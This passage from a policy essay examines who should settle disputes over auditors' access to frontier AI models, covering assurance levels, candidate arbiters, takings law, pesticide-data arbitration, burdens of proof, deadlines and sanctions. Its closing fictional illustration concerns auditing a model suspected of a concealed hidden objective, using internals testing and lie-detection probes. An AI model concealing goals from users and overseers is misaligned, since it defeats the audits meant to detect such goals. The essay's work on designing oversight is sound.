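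The bill's future is uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to two House committees on the day it was introduced. The bill would stop states from imposing audit duties on developers for catastrophic risk, and the sponsors' summary names the Illinois law as a target. If the bill passed before 2028, Illinois might never hold its first compulsory audit. The draft contained similar limits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, as calling such limits a "non-starter".

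### Lower assurance as the price of refusal

Some refusals of access may not need a ruling if the auditor can show how much they reduce confidence in the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions, whereas Charnock's access levels describe what the evaluator receives.

AAL-1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors still depend heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers, and they want the most advanced ones to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and covers risks across the whole organisation. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is yet technically or organisationally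 feasible.

An auditor could respond to a refusal of access by awarding a lower level. For example, if a developer promised an AAL-2 audit but withheld its internal safety records, the auditor could award AAL-1 and explain why. This is quicker than arbitration and doesn't force anyone to reveal a secret. The lower level would matter most if insurers or government buyers demanded a particular one. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits in their purchasing rules, which would give some developers a reason to care about their level.

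They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit whose standards the government would approve. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which could discourage auditors from giving high ratings based on little evidence. It would not resolve a disagreement in which the auditor thinks a document is essential and the developer honestly thinks it is irrelevant.

Evaluators placed inside a company could look for records themselves, which could reduce the number of disputes. The employee-level access that Dario Amodei promised in September would help, but even employees need permission to see some things. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) observes that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything. It suggests that companies first publish who holds which powers, and that an outsider then be given authority by contract and finally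 by law. An access arbiter could develop in the same order, beginning with a clause in an evaluator's contract.

### Five possible arbiters

Courts, regulators, arbitrators and data panels are four existing alternatives to the authority that Kalkar and colleagues propose. The scores below are judgements based on how the existing bodies have performed and, because nobody has tried the proposed authority, on its design.

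| | Court with special master | Sector regulator | Private arbitration | Standing authority for licensed auditors | Independent review panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of power | Good: orders backed by punishment for contempt | Good: a statute, with fines or control over sales | Fair: a contract that courts will enforce | Good, if a statute creates it | Poor: a company's promise |
| Technical skill | Fair: depends on whom the judge can find | Good, once it has enough staff | Good: the parties can choose a specialist | Good: it would hear similar cases repeatedly | Fair: experienced with data, not with models |
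| Ability to guard weights | Fair: can order tests on the developer's servers, but many people may take part | Good: officials can face prosecution for leaks | Good: experts can work in the developer's secured environment | Good, if it inspects on the developer's premises | Poor: designed for records without names |
| Speed | Poor: 20 months for the ChatGPT logs | Fair: weeks to months | Good: a hearing within 135 days, or emergency help in a day | Unknown: no deadline proposed | Fair: no record with urgent cases |
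| Independence from whoever pays | Good: the judge has no stake in the fee | Good, but it may be the requester too | Fair: developers may bring repeat business | Good: companies must pay into a common fund | Fair: the company usually funds it |
| Openness to researchers without a contract | Poor: they need a legal claim | Fair: only where a law such as Article 40 allows it | Poor: they need an agreement | Poor, as proposed | Good: anyone with a sound plan can apply |

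Adding up the scores would be misleading, because skill can't make up for a lack of power. Even a highly skilled panel of scientists is of little use if the developer can ignore its decisions.

The standing authority looks best for compulsory audits. It would see enough disputes to treat similar ones alike and to notice when several auditors wanted the same file. A regulator could do the job almost as well when an auditor and a developer disagree, but it should not rule on its own requests. The Commission's role in Europe has this weakness. Courts are too slow to hear every dispute but are well placed to enforce the authority's rulings.

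Private arbitration is the most practical choice until legislators act, because a developer and an evaluator can agree to it without a new law. Its main weakness is that a large developer may bring an arbitrator many more cases than any evaluator will, which could give the arbitrator a reason to favor the developer. It helps to let each side strike names from a list of candidate arbitrators, as the arbitration provider JAMS does. Paying arbitrators through a fund that neither side controls would also help.

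Independent researchers would do best with a review panel like those that decide who may use drug trial data. A developer could make its promise to support the panel harder to withdraw by funding it the way Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years. The trust holds the members' contracts, and nobody can end one without the trustees' agreement. But the Board still depends on Meta for new money, so a company that no longer wanted a panel could let its money run out.

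A legislature could combine the standing authority and the researchers' panel by letting the authority's members also hear researchers' applications, at least for logs and safety-test results. This would cost less than building a second institution and would give the panel the legal power it lacks.

### Capture and a small pool of experts

An arbiter that deals with the same few companies every month may come to share their views. California will require engineers from competing AI companies in the working groups that help develop its standards and criteria for IVOs. These engineers know the technology, but they also know which rules would be easiest for their employers.

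Kalkar and colleagues propose several safeguards for IVOs that would also suit an arbiter. Assessors could not assess a company in which they or a close relative held shares, or sell advice to the companies they assess. The compulsory fund would remove assessors' fear of losing a customer. An arbiter should also publish its reasons, with the secrets removed, so that outsiders can see whether one side keeps winning.

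Capture by a school of thought is harder to prevent. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, that evaluators and developers' staff often share friends, networks and ideas about AI risk. Kalkar and colleagues think current policy pays too much attention to catastrophes and too little to everyday harm. The FRONTIER bill supports their point. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An IVO could demand the records it needed to assess that risk, but not to find out whether a model discriminates.

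The best answer is to leave the choice of risks to legislators and have the arbiter decide only whether the evidence would help to answer the question. This would reduce the room for bias but not remove it, because someone who thinks a model might kill thousands will accept a greater risk to trade secrets than someone who thinks it won't. Panels should therefore include people who disagree about AI risk, and some members from fields such as medicine or computer security. Kalkar and colleagues admit that political and ideological conflicts of interest are harder to spot than financial ones and need more research.

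The shortage of experts makes all this harder. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper that proposed the assurance levels, lists staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce among its authors. Ten months later, all three organisations were among the four that signed agreements with OpenAI. That isn't improper, but the same few dozen people could easily be designing audits, performing them and judging disputes about them.

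The skilled IVO panel would be the most prone to conflicts of interest, because each IVO would review the work of rivals that might later review its own. It could be lenient in the hope of similar treatment, or harsh in order to take their clients. An access arbiter has an easier task. It needs a handful of people who can judge whether a test requires certain data, such as cryptographers, statisticians and retired judges. It could hire a specialist for the few cases that depended on the inner workings of a model.

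### Theft and delay

An arbiter rarely needs to collect model weights, since its members can inspect them on the developer's own systems. If it did collect them, a spy could steal every company's secrets from one place, as developers may fear. Most disputes will be about whether a test is necessary, and an arbiter can usually decide that from a description of the model and the proposed safeguards.

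The oversight body would be a more attractive target for attackers than any single company because, under the proposal, it would receive every company's full confidential report, including unfixed weaknesses. Illinois reduces this risk by leaving the unredacted report with the developer, but then the state can't easily check whether the redactions were justified. As a safer compromise, officials could read the most sensitive sections at the developer's offices and keep only a cryptographic fingerprint of the file to detect any later changes.

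Delay is the strongest objection. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between a leading laboratory's model releases. At that rate, an arbitration hearing that began on day 135 would come after two more releases, and the full 33-week Article 40 procedure would last long enough for nearly four.

Some cases are less urgent. Logs of an accident or a list of training data can be just as useful six months later, provided the developer is required to keep them. For tests of a new model, the parties could settle most of the terms before the model exists. An IVO that assesses the same company continuously, as the FRONTIER bill proposes, could agree with the company once on the secure room, the staff and the usual records.

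Kalkar and colleagues rightly insist that an IVO's finding about one version of a model should not automatically apply to the next. A ruling on access, however, should carry over by default. If an arbiter has decided that an evaluator may safely test a model's internals through a particular interface, the developer should have to show what has changed before refusing the same test on the next version.

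## The powers and rules an arbiter would need

Parties can create an arbiter by contract if they all consent, but an arbiter needs a statute to give orders to an unwilling developer. In the United States, a developer would probably challenge that statute under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use.

### When forced disclosure requires payment

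American pesticide makers must submit test data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they can sell a product. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million on its data, sued because the agency could use the data to assess rivals' products and release much of it to the public. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets as property. Whether disclosure took that property depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data.

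| Date of submission | What the law promised | Was disclosure a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about the secrecy of test data | No, because Monsanto had no express promise to rely on |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would keep trade secrets confidential | Yes, unless Monsanto received adequate payment |
| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could release most health and safety data | No, because Monsanto knew the terms and accepted them to get a registration |

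Even for the middle period, the Court refused to stop the EPA from using or releasing the data. Monsanto could claim payment afterwards.

Tobacco companies had more success challenging a 1996 Massachusetts law that required them to list each brand's ingredients in order of quantity and let officials publish a list if that "could reduce risks to public health". In *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), two of three First Circuit appeal judges found that the law was a taking, though they disagreed about why. Judge Juan Torruella thought a merely possible health benefit could not justify destroying the secrecy of recipes behind brands worth billions of dollars. He noted that the companies gave Texas similar lists without complaint because Texas kept trade secrets confidential.

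Massachusetts argued that the companies had accepted its terms by choosing to sell there. Torruella replied that a pesticide registration is a valuable government benefit, whereas permission to sell a legal product is not. Most AI developers also sell their models without a licence, so they could raise the same objection to a law that required disclosure to stay on the market. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court described Monsanto's benefit as a licence to sell dangerous chemicals. A government relying on *Monsanto* would therefore have a better case if the model had dangerous abilities, or if developers got something in return for disclosure, such as the help in lawsuits that Connecticut offers verified companies.

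An order for confidential inspection is legally safer than an order to publish. Under *Monsanto*, owners lose a trade secret when they reveal it to people with no duty to protect it, or when the government lets others use it. An auditor who must keep the secret and can't use it to build a rival model leaves the owner's property largely intact.

The developer might still object to the visit. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter their land. The Court made an exception for inspections that are a condition of a licence or similar benefit. Testing through a remote interface is less like entering someone's land, so an arbiter has another reason to prefer it.

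xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now making the takings argument against a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that the law covers models released before it existed. That could help xAI, which had no notice of the duty when it built them. But in March 2026 a district judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he found that the company had not explained what was distinctive about its own datasets or its methods of cleaning them. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that an appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later.

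xAI came closer to winning with its argument that the law compels it to speak, which Bernal thought had a "distinct possibility" of success. An arbiter that ordered confidential access would have less to fear from that argument, because the developer would not have to tell the public anything. At the November hearing, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. An arbiter's statute could answer that by tying every order to a stated question and the evidence needed to answer it.

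The statute should also specify in advance what the arbiter can order, and let developers claim compensation if a court later finds a taking of their property. Holland & Knight (2004), a law firm, pointed out that the tobacco companies in *Reilly* won an injunction blocking the law rather than money. A judge has less reason to block access if the government can pay the owner afterwards.

### Arbitrators who set a price for pesticide data

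The pesticide law that Monsanto challenged also created an arbitration system. A company that wants to sell a similar product can rely on an earlier company's tests if it offers to pay for them, though some data is off limits for ten years. If they can't agree on a price within 90 days, either company can demand binding arbitration. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Arbitration of pesticide data disputes* requires the request to set out the issues and the sum or other remedy sought. Courts can overturn an award only for fraud or similar misconduct.

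Each company has a reason to take part. The earlier company forfeits its claim to payment if it refuses. A newcomer that breaks the rules can lose its application or its existing registration, according to the EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* (2021). The newcomer can start selling before the price is decided.

The Supreme Court held in *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agric. Products Co* (1985) that Congress could choose binding arbitration, with limited review by judges, for the disputes in that case. Pesticide companies had argued that only a court could settle them.

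The system has worked less smoothly than its design suggests, partly because Congress did not tell arbitrators how to calculate a fair price. In an early award, from 1983, they based PPG's payment to Stauffer on the data's value as well as the cost of producing it. A 1986 article in a Columbia University law journal argued that neither this award nor a second one had satisfactorily settled the standard. When the first award reached court, the judge held in *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co* (1986) that Congress had deliberately left the formula to the arbitrators, who were to decide each case independently. Other companies could therefore learn little from the award about what they would have to pay.

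Binding arbitration hasn't kept the companies out of court either. In *Syngenta Crop Protection, Inc. v. Drexel Chemical* (2009), Syngenta sued partway through an arbitration to limit what the panel could consider. Drexel also fought another company, Albaugh, over who should cover the payment to Syngenta and Drexel's own arbitration and legal fees, according to Taft's *Sixth Circuit Limits Contractual Recovery of FIFRA "Data Compensation" Costs*. These cases may make arbitration look worse than it is, since companies that quietly agreed on a price left no court record. But the cases do suggest that an access arbiter needs a written standard, a rule on costs and a ban on most lawsuits until it has ruled.

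Pesticide arbitrators only set a price. The newcomer doesn't need to see the earlier company's data, because the EPA already has it. If the arbitrators make a mistake, one company pays too much, and a later payment could correct the error. But if an access arbiter wrongly orders a developer to hand over its weights, nobody can get them back.

*Union Carbide* only partly supports making an access arbiter's rulings binding, because the case concerned a right to payment that Congress had created, whereas a developer's rights in its secrets come largely from general trade secret law. Judges might reasonably insist on reviewing those rulings for more than fraud. A ruling could still bind both sides unless a court found a legal error or found that the evidence could not support the decision.

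### Who may file, and what each side must prove

Auditors whom the law requires developers to hire clearly need a right to file. Letting academics and journalists file too would bring in questions that no auditor has a contract to ask, but also weak requests and perhaps competitors posing as academics or journalists. The panels that handle drug trial data received few requests for most trials, so an arbiter could probably let a wide range of people file. It could ask for a written research plan and an institution that takes responsibility for the requester's conduct.

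The arbiter should exclude competitors and anyone working for them. Under a comparable rule in pesticide law, the EPA can't give safety data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies unless the company that submitted the data agrees. Developers should also be able to file cases, for instance when an auditor keeps adding to its demands.

The developer should first have to list what it holds, because requesters can't describe records they have never seen. The requester should then make the opening argument, showing that an item is reasonably likely to help answer a stated question and explaining why something less sensitive would not be enough. This resembles the proportionality test in American courts. The requester should not have to show that the item is certain to help, since that would require knowing the answer before looking.

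The developer should have to prove the risk, because it knows its own systems. It should explain who might misuse the material, how they would get it, and how much granting the request would add to the risk it already accepts from its own staff. A signed statement from the engineer in charge of security would be better evidence than a letter from a lawyer.

xAI's case shows what can happen to vaguer claims. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Jones Walker, a law firm, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, so xAI needed to explain why its own situation was different. An arbiter could ask the same of a developer whose competitor had safely allowed a similar test. However, xAI was seeking an emergency order against a law, and anyone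 who does that has to show that they will probably win. The ruling doesn't establish that developers must carry the burden in an ordinary access dispute.

Developers will point out that a detailed account of a security weakness is dangerous, so the arbiter could read it in private with one vetted person from the requester's side. A developer should not have to prove that a theft is more likely than not, because the acceptable risk depends on what could be stolen. A 1% chance might be far too high for weights that could help someone build a weapon, while a 20% chance might be acceptable for an out-of-date planning document.

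Publication should have a stricter test than inspection. In *Reilly*, Torruella objected to a law that let a possible benefit justify making a secret public. An arbiter could order inspection if the evidence would probably help the auditor, but order publication only if readers needed that particular evidence and a summary would not be enough. This rule would disappoint people who want to check an auditor's reasoning themselves, and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies already control too much of what the public knows about their systems. But if every inspection led to publication, developers would fight far more inspections, and with a better legal argument.

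A developer that objects to a request should have to offer another way to answer the question, as platforms must under Article 40. If it offers nothing, the arbiter should start from the requester's proposal. The arbiter should be free to write its own terms. A tougher rule, used in baseball pay disputes, would make it choose one side's final offer unchanged. That would give each side a reason to be moderate, but the arbiter might have to choose between a useless test and an unsafe one.

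### Preservation, deadlines and appeals

Some evidence will disappear while the parties argue, so once someone files a request, the developer should have to keep the relevant version of the model and any logs already in dispute. Storing the model costs little, because a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Keeping users' conversations is harder to justify. In the ChatGPT copyright case, the preservation order covered chats that users had deleted. An automatic duty to preserve conversations should therefore exclude deleted chats unless the arbiter orders otherwise, and should expire after, say, 30 days unless the arbiter renews it. Some useful evidence will be lost, but without these limits anyone could force a company to keep chats that millions of people had deleted, just by filing a form.

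For an unreleased model, 20 working days from request to ruling would be a reasonable limit. The developer could have five days to object and offer an alternative, and the requester three days to reply, leaving 12 for the arbiter. The limit for a dispute about old records could be three months. Short deadlines favour large companies with lawyers ready, so the arbiter's staff should help small requesters put their questions in technical terms.

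A developer that misses the deadline should normally lose its right to object. The arbiter should still decide on safeguards for weights and users' conversations, because users and the public shouldn't suffer for the developer's lateness.

Either side should be able to appeal to a court. If every appeal suspended access, developers could appeal just to gain time, but if none did, a developer might win only after the harm had been done. The arbiter could let supervised testing begin during an appeal but forbid copying. Auditors would still remember what they learned from the tests, but they would have a duty to keep it secret.

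The arbiter should publish its reasons, so that later parties can predict how it would rule and settle more disputes themselves. A published description of a company's safeguards might help a thief, so the arbiter could leave out those details or delay publication until the company had changed the safeguards.

### What happens to those who disobey

The most obvious sanction is a fine that grows each day. It has to exceed what the developer gains by delaying, or a rich company will treat it as a fee for secrecy. An American arbiter might also have to ask a court to impose the fine, because the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that people whom the Securities and Exchange Commission wants to fine for fraud have a right to a jury trial.

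Losing a licence is a stronger threat. It works in pesticide law because a company can't sell without a registration, but most AI developers have no licence to lose. In October 2026 Anthropic told California's governor that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). A court could use such a power when a developer withheld evidence about a serious danger. But developers would know that a judge would rarely block a widely used model over one missing file, because doing so would also harm its customers.

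Some penalties need no licence. If a developer refuses to take part, the arbiter could disregard its claim that an item is a trade secret, much as a pesticide company that refuses to take part forfeits its claim to payment. The arbiter could also assume that the missing evidence would have gone against the developer. This inference is fair when the developer wants something, such as a certificate or a legal defence, but it is a poor way to establish facts about a model. A company that refuses to show the weights might be hiding something, or it might only fear theft. If the arbiter announced on that basis that the model has a hidden objective, it would mislead everyone who relied on the report.

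In that case the better response is a published finding of insufficient evidence. Such a finding is easy to issue and makes no unproven accusation, but readers may learn to ignore it if every audit report contains one. The arbiter could make it more informative by stating what the developer withheld, whether the auditor needed it and whether the developer was defying an order.

Requesters need to face penalties too. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators who mishandle secrets should lose their official status and face further legal consequences. The pesticide law makes wrongful disclosure a crime for government employees and contractors. A legislature could create similar liability for auditors who deliberately leak a developer's weights.

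An honest mistake should carry a lighter penalty, such as suspension and an order to pay for the damage. Large automatic fines would deter careful universities as well as careless ones. The rules should also protect an auditor who confidentially reports an urgent danger to a regulator. Otherwise a duty of secrecy could stop the auditor from giving the warning that the audit was meant to provide.

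### An illustration: testing for a hidden objective

In a fictional example, a licensed auditor wants to know whether a new model has a hidden objective, a goal that it acquired in training and conceals from its users. The auditor asks for a copy of the weights, but the developer offers only the black-box API access that customers have.

On the first day, the arbiter orders the developer to keep the current model, earlier saved versions and the records of its own safety tests. The auditor then explains that it needs to examine the model's internal values and fine-tune the model to see whether the concealed behaviour emerges. It cites the auditing game, in which only the team with the weights and training data found the hidden objective.

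The developer replies that someone could steal the copy from the auditor's cloud storage. It offers 50,000 extra queries, citing Goyal and colleagues' finding that more data can sometimes make up for less access. The auditor answers that access mattered more than data when Goyal and colleagues used probes to detect lies, and that nobody can train a probe on an unidentified objective. The developer correctly points out that access to the internals did not reliably help the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of lie.

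The arbiter finds that the auditor needs to test the internals but doesn't need a copy. The auditing game is better evidence than the lie-detection experiments because it involved the same task, though one game can't show how often the method works. The developer has given a specific reason to fear a copy but none to fear supervised testing on its own servers. The arbiter makes five orders:

1. Two vetted auditors may examine the internals and fine-tune a temporary version of the model for 15 working days.
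2. The weights, including the fine-tuned version, must stay on the developer's servers.
3. The developer must prove that the auditors are testing the model it intends to release, and may not read the auditors' test plans.
4. The auditors may publish their conclusions. The arbiter will settle any dispute over redactions.
5. If the results are inconclusive, the auditors may ask to search the training data on the developer's premises.

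The last order is necessary because the auditing game did not show whether the weights would have been enough without the training data. If the developer disobeys, the auditor reports insufficient evidence on hidden objectives, the arbiter asks a court for a daily fine, and the model gets no certificate.

Suppose a university group makes the same request, but nobody has vetted its members or its security. Its need is just as great, but the risk is higher. The arbiter could offer to vet two members. If there isn't time for that, a vetted expert could run the group's tests on the developer's servers and return the results after checking them for secrets. The group couldn't follow up on surprises as they appeared, so the arbiter should allow at least three rounds of tests. A flat refusal would be justified only if the tests themselves were too dangerous or the developer could not run them safely.

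The ruling changes more if the licensed auditor wants a million users' conversations to look for signs of the objective in everyday use. Keeping weights on the developer's servers prevents copying, which is the main harm, but reading private conversations is itself a harm, even in a locked room. The developer can't waive its users' privacy, so the arbiter should appoint someone to represent them.

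The arbiter would first send the auditor to the developer's own test logs, which contain no customers' conversations. If those were not enough, the arbiter could approve a random sample of customers' conversations, without names or deleted chats. About 30,000 conversations would probably be enough to find behaviour that occurs in one in 10,000, and about 300,000 for behaviour that occurs in one in 100,000. Software chosen by the auditor could search the sample on the developer's servers. People would then read only the conversations it flagged and a small random selection of the rest, to check what it had missed.

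| Request | Main danger | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed auditor, weights | Theft of a copy | Testing on the developer's servers, including fine-tuning |
| University group without vetting, weights | Theft, or a leak by someone nobody has checked | Vetting, or a vetted expert who runs the group's tests in several rounds |
| Licensed auditor, user logs | Strangers reading private conversations | Internal test logs first, then a random sample that software searches before people read any of it |
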